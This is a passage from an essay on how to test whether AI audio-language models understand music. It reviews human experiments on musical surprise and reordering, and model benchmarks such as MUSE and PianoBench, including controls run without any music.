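A chord can be unexpected because it is rare in the style or because it sounds unlike what came just before. Cheung and colleagues (2024) separated these two causes by comparing IDyOM with a model of the ear. The ear model simulates how the inner ear responds to sound, keeps a gradually fading trace of the last few seconds, and measures how much each new chord differs from that trace. It contains no information about which chords usually follow which.

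Twenty-five people, 13 of them musicians, rated how surprising they found each chord in the 30 progressions. When the surprise calculated by IDyOM rose by one standard deviation, musicians' ratings rose by 0.53 and non-musicians' by 0.32. For the ear model, the figures were 0.22 and 0.18. The effects hardly changed when the researchers put both measures into one equation, so listeners seem to use both sources of expectation.

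At an average level of uncertainty, people found a chord more pleasant if it differed in sound from the preceding ones (+0.19) but less pleasant if it was improbable in the style (−0.31).

A model that registered only contrast in the sound would sometimes agree with listeners without any grasp of harmony. A fair test therefore has to vary the musical probability while keeping the sound contrast the same, or measure each separately in the analysis.

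### Disagreement about the human pattern

Studies disagree about how surprise and uncertainty interact, which makes the interaction harder to use as a test of a model. Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025), in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, asked two large groups to choose among melodies that varied in surprise and uncertainty. Intermediate predictability was again the most popular, but the interaction was reversed, with people preferring small surprises in melodies with low uncertainty and larger ones in melodies with high uncertainty. Equations that included this interaction also predicted which genres individuals liked and how much pleasure they took in real compositions.

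Mas-Herrero was also an author of the 2019 melody study, and both papers take their results as support for the idea that musical pleasure rewards learning. That idea is evidently loose enough to fit opposite findings. If listeners like a note to be about one bit more surprising than they expected on average, they will want about 2.2 bits of surprise in the first phrase of the worked example and 4 bits in a phrase as uncertain as the second, which is the 2025 pattern. If unsure listeners instead mainly want a guess confirmed, they will want less surprise as uncertainty rises, which is the 2019 pattern. Both preferences sound reasonable, and the theory doesn't predict which should prevail.

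The evidence that listeners prefer intermediate surprise is mixed. A review of 57 studies found that liking rose and then fell in only 15. Another 35 found only a rise or only a fall, which might be half of the same curve.

Korkor and colleagues expected to find the full curve but did not. They made 20 versions of each of ten short melodies, including the original, by replacing a single note with progressively less probable ones. After learning the originals, 182 people rated 100 versions each for liking and surprise, and said whether each contained an error. Participants liked the most predictable versions best, and liking fell as the note became less probable. The note's surprise value explained 61% of the variance in the average liking ratings. In a second experiment, with 93 people, the preference for predictable notes was just as strong for melodies the participants hadn't learned.

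The instructions in the first experiment may have led people to prefer the expected notes. They said that a "student improviser" was playing and might make errors, so listeners had reason to suspect that an unusual note was a mistake. The melodies were also short and conventional, which left little room for the music to develop after a surprising note.

These results make it risky to use any single paper's findings as the standard for a model. The most defensible test gives people and the model the same passages and questions, then compares their answers. If the listeners showed the 2025 interaction on a set of melodies and the model reproduced the 2019 one, the model would be wrong on that test, even though it matched a published result.

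### Giving the test to a model

The passages should be new, because a model may have read about a famous melody or learned its ratings. Suppose a composer writes two openings in the same style. After the first, three notes could come next, with the probabilities from the worked example (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1). After the second, one note has a probability of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each, which gives an uncertainty of about 2.8 bits. The composer then finishes each opening twice, once with its most likely note and once with a note that has a probability of 0.1. The unlikely note has 3.3 bits of surprise in both cases, and it can be the same pitch on the same instrument.

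With many such sets, a researcher can fit the ratings to an equation like the one for Cheung's listeners:

rating = a + b × surprise + c × uncertainty + d × surprise × uncertainty

A model that only gave higher ratings to typical music would have a negative b and a d close to zero. If a model responded only to the final notes, changing the opening while keeping the ending would not change the effect of the unusual note. A model that followed the music as listeners do would have a d with the same sign and about the same size as theirs. If listeners' ratings rise and then fall, the equation also needs squared terms for surprise and uncertainty.

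Each opening needs both a likely and an unlikely ending because the openings may differ in quality. Comparing the model's judgments of the two endings removes the effect of its general judgment of the opening. The gap between those judgments can then be compared across the two openings, after adjusting for how surprising the likely notes were, to show whether context changed the effect of surprise.

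The effects are small, so measuring them requires a fine rating scale. An audio-language model that answers with a single whole number will often give both versions the same rating. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, would detect a shift from 3.6 to 3.5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this method with generated clips.

A simpler check should come first: whether the model prefers melodies played forwards to the same melodies played backwards. In *Evidence of a metacognitive illusion in judgments about the effects of music* (2023), 122 people rated piano melodies played forwards and backwards. On average, they rated the forward versions 26 points above the scale's neutral midpoint and the backward versions 31 points below it. Playing a melody backwards keeps its pitches but destroys the progressions that listeners have learned to expect.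 A model that liked both versions equally would be responding to something other than the order of the notes, and there would be no point in running the finer test.

A negative result on the finer test is harder to interpret. IDyOM's probabilities approximate the expectations of a listener raised on Western folk songs and hymns. A model trained on a large library of recordings may have different expectations, so its ratings could follow its own surprise perfectly and still be unrelated to IDyOM's estimates of surprise. The researcher can repeat the analysis with the model's own probabilities if it generates music one note at a time, but not if it only gives scores. An audio-language model can at least be asked how surprising a note was. Korkor and colleagues' design suits this well because it collects liking, surprise and errors for the same melodies. It could distinguish a model that fails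 to detect a surprising note from one whose surprise ratings match people's but whose liking ratings are unrelated to surprise.

The question about errors bears on Davies's requirement that a listener can tell a surprising continuation from a blunder. Korkor and colleagues' participants had an even chance of reporting an error when a note reached 6.8 bits of surprise, a probability of about 1 in 114. In the second experiment the threshold was 8.6 bits, or about 1 in 380, and people were more forgiving of improbable notes in jazz. Improbability alone accounted for about a fifth of the variation in these reports, and allowing for differences between participants raised this to 30–38%. A model that classified every note beyond a fixed threshold as a mistake would therefore miss distinctions that listeners make.

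Context also includes whatever else a person has heard in the session. In *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* (2023), Albury, Bianco and colleagues played 24 excerpts from the Western repertoire to 74 people, 24 plain melodies written for an experiment to another 78, and both sets mixed together to a third group of 83. On a scale from 1 to 7, average liking for the repertoire was 4.35 when people heard it alone and 4.99 when they heard it in the mixture. Average liking for the plain melodies was 3.93 alone and 3.35 in the mixture. The gap between the sets grew from 0.42 to 1.64, even though the melodies were the same.

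A model that scores one clip at a time cannot show the effect of earlier melodies on a rating. This may not be a defect, since a melody's worth doesn't depend on which one came before it. But it can distort a comparison with people who heard 50 melodies in a row. To reduce the distortion, researchers can give an audio-language model the earlier melodies in the same session, or collect human ratings over enough random orders that the effect of any one preceding melody averages out.

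### Why good prediction is not yet good judgment

This theory resembles the way developers train language models, and a forum post titled *music taste is also a next token prediction* makes the comparison explicitly. Training adjusts a language model to give a higher probability, p, to each next piece of text, which reduces the average surprise, −log p, over the training text. A model trained this way on music would be similar to IDyOM but far more powerful. The post's title suggests that such a model would have taste.

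But Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017), in *Predictions and the brain*, distinguish the question "What is the next chord?" from the question of how much the listener will like it. They complain that researchers sometimes confuse errors in predicting the sound with errors in predicting the reward. A listener might know exactly which chord is coming but misjudge how good it will feel, or correctly expect to love the next chord without knowing what it will be.

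Prediction alone doesn't determine whether more or less surprise makes music better. If a piece repeated one note for three minutes, a good predictor would soon give the next repetition a probability of 0.99, and each note would carry about 0.01 bits of surprise. If low surprise meant high quality, this piece would rank near the top. If high surprise meant high quality, a random string of notes would rank above most of Mozart. The researchers avoid both errors by fitting an equation that connects IDyOM's numbers to people's ratings, so IDyOM supplies the expectations and the listeners supply the preferences. Two listeners could share every expectation and still disagree about a piece. In Korkor and colleagues' first experiment, some people minded improbable notes much less than others did, and those people were also slower to call such notes errors.

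A note's surprise value also doesn't reflect what comes after it. A foreign note in the fourth bar of a song might prepare a change of key in the twelfth, or the composer might never refer to it again. IDyOM gives the note the same value in both cases, because it calculates from what has already sounded. A critic who hears the whole song would probably praise the note in the first case and object to it in the second. Kivy had this kind of relation in mind when he defended large-scale form, and a method built on short sequences of notes largely misses it. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite evidence that listeners notice violations of longer-range structure.

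The people in these experiments also rated how much they liked the music or how pleasant it was, not how good it was. Someone can find a chord unpleasant and still think it exactly right for the song. A model that matches these ratings has matched people's responses to expectation, which is some evidence that it follows music as they do. Testing its judgment would require asking both people and the model how well made each passage is, and checking whether both sets of answers vary with expectation in the same way.

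### Music that works by other means

Enjoyment of some music may depend little on expectation. In a piece made from recorded sounds, such as trains and voices, a listener may enjoy the texture of each sound without guessing what comes next. Listeners often find it hard to form definite expectations about pitch in atonal music, which has no home key, yet some people love it. *Atonal Music* (2019) suggests that researchers emphasise prediction partly because most brain studies of musical pleasure have used music in major and minor keys, which sets up clear expectations that a composer can break.

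The selection of participants strengthens this worry. Before their 2019 experiment, Gold and colleagues excluded three volunteers who had named jazz or atonal music among their favourite genres, because IDyOM had learned from folk and classical melodies. This was sensible for their purpose, but the baseline therefore comes from listeners whose taste already suited the theory.

A defender of the theory could reply that people who know a style well form expectations about loudness, density or tone colour when pitch offers few cues. Researchers can study such expectations without IDyOM by asking people to mark surprises as they listen. Shany, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness*, had 20 trained musicians do this for piano pieces by Philip Glass, Mussorgsky and Ligeti. When other people listened, the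 marked moments coincided with changes in how pleasant and arousing they found the music. But the musicians often disagreed about where the surprises were. They identified 34 in the Glass, and an average of only seven of the 20 musicians had marked each one.

The reply lets the theory cover more kinds of music but makes it less precise. For now, the test is best limited to styles in which human listeners show a clear relation between expectation and liking. If a model's judgments of a collage of train noises did not vary with pitch surprise, that would not show whether the model understood the piece.

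### Scruton's objection

Roger Scruton objected more generally to explaining music through cognitive science. He thought that we understand music through the movement we hear in tones, which is part of how a person experiences it. A theory of how the brain processes sequences of sound may explain what makes such hearing possible, but it leaves out what the listener understands. If someone asks why a cadence is so moving, an answer in terms of probabilities gives a cause of the response, while a critic would give a reason, perhaps that the melody has been moving toward this note since the opening and reaches it only when the accompaniment has fallen silent.

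Scruton is right about the formulas, which contain nothing specific to music and apply just as well to the order of cars in a street. A model could satisfy the equation for ratings without hearing anything as movement. Expectation also can't be the whole standard for evaluating music, since saying that a sonata has 2.2 bits of excess surprise doesn't explain what is good about it.

His objection matters less for the test, which doesn't need the theory to explain what musical understanding is. The test only needs a pattern that appears in people who follow the music and that a judge responding to clean sound or a famous name would be unlikely to reproduce. A doctor can use a knee reflex to check a nerve without supposing that walking consists of reflexes. If listeners' ratings of the same note change with the bars before it, and a model's ratings never do, the model is missing something that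 affects how people hear the note, whichever account of hearing is correct.

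## Testing whether a change to the music is noticed

Levinson counts sensitivity to alteration among the signs of basic musical understanding. An experimenter can test this by playing two versions of a passage and asking whether they differ, but a listener who understands music also disregards many differences. She still recognises "Happy Birthday" when someone starts it on a higher note, but a single note outside the key makes her wince.

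A good test needs both kinds of change. With wrong notes alone, a program could get full marks by answering "different" whenever two recordings were not identical. With transposed melodies alone (the same tune moved to another key), a program could get full marks by always answering "same". Mixing the two exposes both programs, and a simple measure from medical testing summarises the result:

J = share of real changes reported − share of harmless changes reported

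Both programs score 0. A listener who reports 80% of the wrong notes and mistakes 10% of the transpositions for a different tune scores 0.7.

The size of a change in the sound poorly predicts how large it seems to listeners. In their 2004 review, Tillmann and Bigand describe pairs of long melodies that differed in little more than their first five notes. Both trained and untrained listeners thought that more than 40% of the notes had changed. One opening put the melody in A minor and the other in G major, so a later A sounded stable in the first version and unstable in the second.

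### Playing a piece in the wrong order

Experiments since the 1980s suggest that listeners often don't notice the order of a piece's parts, although music theorists have generally assumed that they must.

Most classical pieces end in the key they began in. In 1987 Nicholas Cook altered excerpts lasting from 30 seconds to six minutes so that some ended in a different key, and had first-year music students rate their coherence, completeness, pleasure and expressiveness. The change of key affected ratings only for the 30-second excerpts, and only for coherence and completeness. West-Marvin and Brinkman later asked musicians whether excerpts of under two minutes ended in their opening key. The musicians were right 64% of the time, and the composers among them 48%, no better than guessing.

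Vladimir Konečni found that people's ratings hardly changed when he reordered the movements of a Beethoven sonata or Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. The musicologist Batt objected that these blocks were too large and suggested rearranging sections within the first movement of Mozart's Symphony in G minor. Karno and Konečni did this in 1992, and neither music students nor untrained listeners rated the altered movement significantly lower for interest, pleasure or their wish to own a recording. Tillmann and Bigand point out, though, that average ratings tended to be higher for Mozart's order, so the experiment may have missed a small effect.

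Tillmann and Bigand (1996), in *Does Formal Musical Structure Affect Perception of Musical Expressiveness?*, divided recordings of a Bach gigue, a Mozart allegretto and a twelve-tone gigue by Schönberg into much shorter chunks, of about six seconds each, and joined them in reverse order. Each chunk still played forwards. Forty students with little or no musical training rated the pieces on 29 scales, such as joyful to sad. Half heard the originals and half heard the reordered versions.

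The choice of piece accounted for about 97% of the experimental variance in the ratings. Reversal made no reliable difference to ratings of the Bach or the Mozart, even on the scale for coherence. It made a small difference to ratings of the Schönberg, the piece with the least formal structure of the three.

The researchers then explained what they had done and asked the students which version they had heard. In the group that heard the originals, 77% answered correctly, compared with 43% in the other group. The remaining 57% of the second group said "original", so much of the first group's 77% probably reflects a readiness to assume that music is as the composer left it, rather than recognition of coherent music. The 20-point difference in how often the two groups said "original" is small enough to arise by chance with 20 people in each group. The researchers had also presented the reversed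 pieces as excerpts that might not start or finish in the usual place, which gave listeners a reason to excuse an odd opening.

### Hearing that something is wrong

Nobody in that experiment heard both versions of a piece. In *Music in the Moment?*, Lalitte and Bigand (2006) played both versions to 40 people, half of them musicians with about ten years of training. They took the first three minutes of three popular pieces and three contemporary ones, by Ligeti, Xenakis and Leroux, and shuffled 28 or 29 short chunks of each, avoiding joins with an obvious jolt in sound, beat or harmony. They told the listeners that two sound engineers, one experienced and one not, had reassembled the pieces. The listeners pressed a key whenever a join sounded wrong, rated how much they liked the piece from 0 to 20, and guessed which engineer had made it.

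Listeners missed most of the wrong joins. Their key presses equaled 17% of the number of wrong joins in popular music and 13% in contemporary music. These figures overstate how many joins they noticed, because people also pressed the key two or three times during an unaltered piece. Subtracting those false alarms leaves about 10% for popular music and 4% for contemporary music.

Their overall impressions were better.

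| Listeners and music | Liking: original, shuffled | Chose "inexperienced engineer": original, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, popular | 14.2, 13.3 | 17%, 47% |
| Musicians, popular | 13.2, 11.6 | 32%, 73% |
| Untrained, contemporary | 7.0, 6.7 | 52%, 75% |
| Musicians, contemporary | 10.0, 9.7 | 22%, 48% |

Listeners suspected the shuffled versions far more often than they could find a fault in them. They liked the shuffled popular pieces slightly less, but the drop in liking for contemporary music was too small to be reliable. Musicians and untrained listeners were about equally sensitive to the shuffling.

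Training mattered more when Tillmann, Bigand and Madurell (1998), in *Local versus global processing of harmonic cadences*, gave 57 students a set of musical puzzles. Each was a minuet of about 20 seconds, cut in half, and the students had to join the halves in the most coherent order. In some minuets, the first half ended with a half cadence, which works like a comma, and the second with an authentic cadence, which works like a full stop. In others, the first half moved to a neighbouring key and ended with an authentic cadence there, so it sounded finished although the piece had not returned to its home key. In a third group, both halves ended with an authentic cadence in the home key.

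| End of the first half | Untrained | Amateurs | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 84% | 95% | 97% |
| Full stop in a neighbouring key | 39% | 61% | 68% |
| Full stop in the home key | 61% | 68% | 76% |

The table shows how often each group chose the composer's order, where guessing would give 50%. The minuets in the middle row contain the false endings needed to test London's requirement, and they fooled many people. In an earlier experiment, eleven students rated how complete each half sounded on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of the two halves differed by an average of 3.75 points when the first half ended with a comma, but by only 0.35 when it ended with a full stop in the neighbouring key. The students evidently understood the cadences but judged them without considering the key of the whole piece.

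### What this does to Levinson and Kivy

These results favour Levinson's view that moment-to-moment listening matters most. If large-scale form contributed heavily to enjoyment, rearranging a Mozart movement should have made it less enjoyable, at least for the music students.

The six-second experiments are harder for Levinson to explain, because on his view breaking so many local connections should have done much more damage. He could reply that the researchers chose joins smooth enough to convince. That would explain the unchanged ratings in 1996, but not why Lalitte and Bigand's listeners became suspicious. Some of the joins those listeners caught had a sudden change of loudness or an interrupted chord progression, which Levinson can accept. At others, a musical development came too early given what had gone before, and hearing that requires some sense of where one is in the piece.

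Kivy's defenders can reasonably reply that he never claimed students would grasp a piece's form after hearing it once or twice. The skill he described takes practice, and the puzzle results fit that, since musicians did better than untrained students on all three kinds of minuet. Tillmann and Bigand accept that form may matter more after repeated hearings. A scale for pleasure or interest may also miss the particular satisfaction Kivy found in a theme's return.

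Brain research gives his side some further support. In *Hierarchical neural integration of musical structure during expert performance*, Williams, Iordan and colleagues (2026) had expert pianists sight-read a Tchaikovsky suite in a scanner, with the score either intact or shuffled in segments of one, two or eight bars. The more intact the music was, the more similar the activity in the pianists' motor regions. Edits in the audio can't explain the effect, because the researchers shuffled the score instead of a recording and every version used the same piano sound at the same volume. The pianists' brains responded to order over fairly long spans. This fits Repp's suggestion that listeners process form without being aware of it, though it doesn't show that the pianists valued the intact version more.

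Still, the musicians in the puzzle had played an instrument for 11.5 years on average, and they misordered about a third of the minuets with a false ending. If trained people lose track of the home key within 20 seconds, following that key probably isn't the main source of most listeners' pleasure in a symphony. The experiments support Levinson's view for people hearing unfamiliar music, but they have hardly tested Kivy's claim about practised listeners who know the piece well.

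A test of a model therefore can't treat the composer's order as the correct answer. A model that marked down every rearranged piece would judge differently from most people, including most trained people. It has to notice the changes that people notice, without marking a piece down for the ones they don't.

However, a listener can notice a change without objecting to it. A good sound engineer might hear all 28 joins and still find the piece charming. Superhuman detection is therefore not a flaw in a model, as long as its judgment of the music changes about as much as people's judgments do.

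### How models handle smaller changes

*The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, October 2025) makes the most direct comparison of models with people on changes of this kind, using ten listening tasks of 20 questions each. The researchers composed and recorded the music themselves, in clips averaging 14 seconds, so no model could have read about it. They tested four models and 200 online listeners, after excluding 34 people who failed a check that they were wearing headphones. Listeners received the same instructions and worked examples as most of the models. Five of the tasks are relevant to this section.

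| Task | Guessing | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All listeners | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a transposed melody | 50% | 50% | 52% | 57% | 81% | 93% | 100% |
| Detect an out-of-key note | 50% | 50% | 73% | 92% | 100% | 74% | 90% |
| Name a melody's overall shape | 25% | 25% | 23% | 57% | 97% | 70% | 95% |
| Detect a change of key | 50% | 60% | 62% | 68% | 88% | 65% | 92% |
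| Group beats in threes, fours or fives | 33% | 40% | 33% | 38% | 47% | 44% | 73% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average listener on eight of the ten tasks, though Carone and colleagues emphasise the gap between models and expert musicians. The model trailed the musicians on seven tasks, but there were only six musicians. Each of their percentages is based on about 60 answers, so the large gap for metre is probably real, while the gap of three or four points for key changes could easily be due to chance.

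In the first two rows, Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than ordinary listeners at detecting a note that didn't belong, but worse at recognising a melody in a new key. The model may be too ready to report a difference. The accuracy figures don't show whether it is, because they don't separate calling a transposed tune different from calling a different tune the same. Reporting J or the two error rates would settle this. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its score for transposition to 98%, but lowered its score for matching rhythms from 97% to 88%.

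The follow-up *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (Carone, Ripollés and Roman, 2025) gave models some of the same music either as sound or as a list of notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised transposed melodies in 80% to 95% of cases from sound, depending on the instructions, and in every case from notes. Its correct answers from sound may not mean that it followed the tune. In one example, the melody begins by going up, but the model's transcription begins by going down. The model made the same mistake with the transposed copy, which it placed exactly the right distance above the first. Comparing the two transcriptions would therefore give the correct answer, that the clips matched, although neither transcription resembled the music.

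### Newer models

MUSE's models date from 2025, and *PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave related tests to later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the contour of a sequence of separate notes 15.0% of the time and Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus 15.6%, while a simple pitch-tracking program reached 61.7%. In MUSE, the model only had to choose among four broad shapes, so this result doesn't mean that Gemini has become worse. The answer format matters in *PitchBench* too, where a choice of five answers raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at naming single notes from 7.1% to 58.7%. Most people can't name an isolated note either, so that failure isn't a sign of inhuman hearing. It is more worrying that Gemini 3.1 Pro could tell which of two notes was higher only 71% of the time. The benchmark has no human baseline.

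The same model does much better at some comparisons. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) reports that the model's ranking of music transcription systems correlated at 0.97 with human preferences when the researchers balanced the order of presentation. The correlation for Gemini 3 Flash was −0.05. Averages over whole systems are easier to match than judgments of single clips, but the result shows that a model can compare versions of music much as people do even if it is poor at naming what it hears.

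Listeners also ignore changes in speed, but only within limits. *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abbood, Fu and Collier, 2026) built on a 1991 experiment with eight well-known tunes, including "Yankee Doodle". People typically recognised the tunes when each note lasted between 0.16 and 1.28 seconds. With longer notes they heard every pitch clearly but lost the melody.

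Most of the 21 models recognised only about one tune in eight at normal speed. When the researchers supplied labelled recordings of all the candidates, seven models did well enough to continue, and most of those did best at about the speeds that suit people. But when the researchers changed the speed of the labelled recordings, the models' best speed changed with it, so the range of speeds at which they did well came largely from the examples, unlike a person's. Replacing the titles with codes such as "D4" also improved accuracy, partly because some models had been answering "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" too often. Resemblance to the human pattern is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless it persists when researchers change the examples and labels.

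There is less evidence on reordering. *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) reports that shuffling short segments of the input sharply raised the average surprise of models that predict music one small piece at a time. Shuffling long segments barely changed it, because the models adapted to each new segment soon after the join. The effect on average surprise was confined to the joins, as a strict version of Levinson's view would predict. However, average surprise doesn't measure how good the music is.

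A score can also stay unchanged because the model doesn't register the order of events in the music. *Don't CLAP* (2026) tested whether models that match music to written descriptions can tell which of two instruments enters first. They scored between 0.497 and 0.538, where guessing gives 0.5. A scorer built on such a model could give a symphony and its rearrangement the same mark, much as Karno and Konečni's listeners did. To tell such a model from a human listener, a test has to include rearrangements that people do mind.

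### A reordering test for a current model

Suppose a researcher commissions 40 new pieces of two or three minutes in familiar popular and classical styles, and has software perform them from the score. Performing every version afresh leaves no trace of editing at the joins. Each piece then exists in six versions besides the original:

- the whole piece in another key
- a single out-of-key note in the melody
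- an ending in the wrong key
- two large sections exchanged, with smooth transitions
- phrases of about six seconds in random order
- single bars in random order

Existing research suggests that people will accept the new key, usually catch the wrong note, and mostly overlook the wrong ending and the exchanged sections. Shuffling phrases should lower liking by one or two points out of 20 and make people much more suspicious. Shuffling bars should have a larger effect. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners heard units of two and eight bars as meaningful events, but not single bars.

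These expectations come from different pieces and different questions, so trained and untrained listeners need to hear the new pieces as well. *STAR-Bench* (2025) asks models to put three shuffled clips of everyday sound back in order, and it avoids this problem by using only sounds with one possible sequence. Music often has several plausible orders, so the listeners' responses have to serve as the standard.

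Lalitte and Bigand's questions, which ask for a rating of each version from 0 to 20 and whether an experienced or an inexperienced editor assembled it, would suit a model well. Asking it to locate the bad joins would be less useful, since *Heard But Not Said* (2026) found that most models gave times that hardly depended on the sound when asked when something happens in a track. The model should hear each version in a separate session so that it can't compare the files, and the researcher should repeat the test with different instructions and examples.

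The test compares the model's average drop in rating for each kind of change with the listeners' average drop. Suppose listeners' ratings drop by 0.2 points when sections are swapped, 1.3 when phrases are out of order and 6 when bars are. A model that doesn't register order would show no drop for any of these changes, which would nearly match the listeners on sections but be far off on bars. A model that penalised any departure from the usual form might show drops of 5, 5 and 6, matching the listeners on bars but not on sections or phrases. Drops of 0.3, 1.5 and 5 would be close to the listeners' pattern. If the model also gave the transposed version the same rating as the original, neither insensitivity to order nor a penalty for all change could explain its ratings.

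## Testing whether a model listens or answers from words

If a model gives a piece and a reordered version of it the same rating, it may have detected the new order and judged it equally good. Or it may have based the rating on a title or the wording of the question, in which case it would have given silence the same rating. People also hold opinions about works they have never seen or heard, and philosophers disagree about whether those opinions are legitimate aesthetic judgments.

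### Judging a work on someone's word

In 1980 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim described what he called the acquaintance principle. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value require "first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can pass them to another only "within very narrow limits". Something seems wrong, for example, if a person tells you that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing and then admits she has never seen it, though nobody minds if she tells you that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal without having been there. Kant had a similar view. He wrote that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not make him truly agree.

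The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls people who reject second-hand judgments pessimists and people who accept them optimists. They disagree about pure testimony, where the speaker gives a verdict without reasons. In *How to Form Aesthetic Belief* (2006), Hopkins sides with Kant on testimony but points out that the acquaintance principle could mean either that nobody can learn that a work is beautiful by being told, or that people can learn it this way but shouldn't form their opinions on that basis. Hopkins later developed the second reading. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen supports it by arguing that borrowing a judgment is like taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon, because the point of engaging with art is to work out a judgment.

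Aaron Meskin is more permissive. He thinks testimony about beauty could in principle be as good as testimony about anything else, but that we are right to be wary of it because snobbery and poor education make many of the people who offer it unreliable. Optimists also have some good examples, such as the belief that a lost work was magnificent, which few people object to even though nobody alive can check it. Jon Robson suspects that we take many more of our aesthetic opinions from others than we like to think.

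A language model trained on reviews relies on testimony to an extreme degree. It has processed more verdicts than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it may never have received any sound. If the optimists are right, such a model could know that a famous recording is good. But even Meskin grants that testimony may never provide appreciation, and two other limits matter more for a test. Testimony covers only works that somebody has discussed, and it doesn't change when the work does. If the pianist plays the same sonata badly tomorrow, last year's review will still be favorable. A model that only repeated reviews would therefore fail the working definition of understanding, whichever side is right about knowledge.

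The acquaintance principle also rules out inferring a work's beauty from a description of it. A model can do this even when nobody has reviewed the piece, by guessing from what is usually true of music of that kind. The same kind of guessing works surprisingly well on questions about what a recording contains.

### Asking the questions without the music

In a no-music control, researchers ask a model the usual questions without the music and count the correct answers to measure how well it can guess. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are you really listening?*, testing 11 text-only language models on MuChoMusic, a leading set of 1,187 multiple-choice questions about recordings. Under the standard instructions, the models often declined to answer because they had received no audio, so the researchers told them to guess.

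Random guessing among four answers would give 25%. Eight of the 11 models scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. One audio-language model, OpenMU, scored lower than the text-only model it was built from. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random noise, the audio models they could test lost little accuracy, and one improved.

The answer options revealed a lot about the clips. One question asked for the genre of a clip and offered acoustic folk, techno, "features acoustic guitars" and indie folk. The third option isn't a genre, but it suggests that the clip contains acoustic guitars, which makes techno unlikely. Ten of the 11 models correctly chose indie folk. Another question asked which instrument starts the piece. Llama 3.1 70B correctly chose acoustic guitar, reasoning that songs often open with one.

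Zang and colleagues then kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options with ones that a small text-only model was likely to choose. On the new version, text-only models scored close to chance, and the audio models dropped to chance or below when they received noise. A high score is therefore much better evidence that a model uses the audio, though some of the original questions remain poor, such as one that asks who the primary vocalist is and expects the answer "Male".

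The control also works for written music. *Music I Care About* (2026) replaced scores with well-formed but meaningless notation, and replaced recordings and images of scores with noise. Accuracy clearly fell but stayed above chance.

### PianoBench

The most informative use of the control so far is *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, November 2026). It contains 250 multiple-choice questions about piano passages, 2 to 20 seconds long, from 162 instructional videos. The teachers in these videos play something and then talk about it, so their remarks supplied the answers. The questions range from single notes and chords to accompaniment and style. One language model proposed questions from the teachers' commentary, a second suggested ten wrong answers for each, and a third estimated, without the music, how tempting each wrong answer was. A researcher on the team with musical training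 then listened to the passages and chose the final questions and options.

Each passage is available as the piano audio from the video, a new performance by a virtual piano, and a text list of notes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers some of the models gave when they received the audio from the video.

| Model | No music | Sound | Gain from sound | Notes as text | Gain from notes |
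|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 80.4 | +16.8 | 89.2 | +25.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0 | 63.2 | +11.2 | 57.2 | +5.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8 | 55.6 | +6.8 | 86.8 | +38.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 64.0 | +2.0 | 88.8 | +26.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B (open) | 44.8 | 45.2 | +0.4 | 58.4 | +13.6 |
| GPT 6 Astra (text only) | 56.8 | – | – | 93.2 | +36.4 |

Without the music, every model still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, despite the effort that went into the wrong answers. Bradshaw and colleagues suspect that the person who made the final selection reintroduced clues. They therefore judge each model by how much its score improves when the music is included.

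The second and fourth rows show why. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus scored almost the same with sound, at 64.0% and 63.2%, but the recordings helped Qwen much more. They added a net 28 correct answers out of 250 for Qwen and only five for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had already scored 62.0% from the wording alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well without music as these two did with it. Someone who saw only the scores with sound would conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen listen equally well.

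The gain has a weakness of its own, because a model that guesses well has less room to improve. Dividing the gain by the room left corrects for this:

share of the remaining errors removed = (score with music − score without) / (100 − score without)

This gives 46% (16.8/36.4) for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% (11.2/48) for Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus. Gemini, the best listener, therefore has a larger lead on this measure than in plain gains.

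Sound changed the open models' scores by between −1.6 and +6.0 points. Six points is 15 questions, and the smaller changes could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 42 questions is too large to be chance, so sound substantially helps at least one current model. The text results are better still, with GPT 6 Astra getting only 17 questions wrong when given the list of notes. Bradshaw and colleagues traced five of those errors to faulty transcriptions or a wrong answer key. The others mostly concerned patterns spread over many notes, such as a waltz-like accompaniment.

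The gap between notes and sound was already clear a year earlier. In October 2025, Carone and colleagues, who also ran the MUSE listening tests, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify chords as major, minor, dominant or diminished. It was right at least 98% of the time from notes but only 14% to 52% from sound, depending on the instructions. When scoring how syncopated drum patterns were, it got 80% to 100% right from notes and 20% to 65% from sound. These tests had only 44 chords and 20 rhythms, and their questions differed from PianoBench's, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show how much listening improved in between.

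### What the sound adds to a guess

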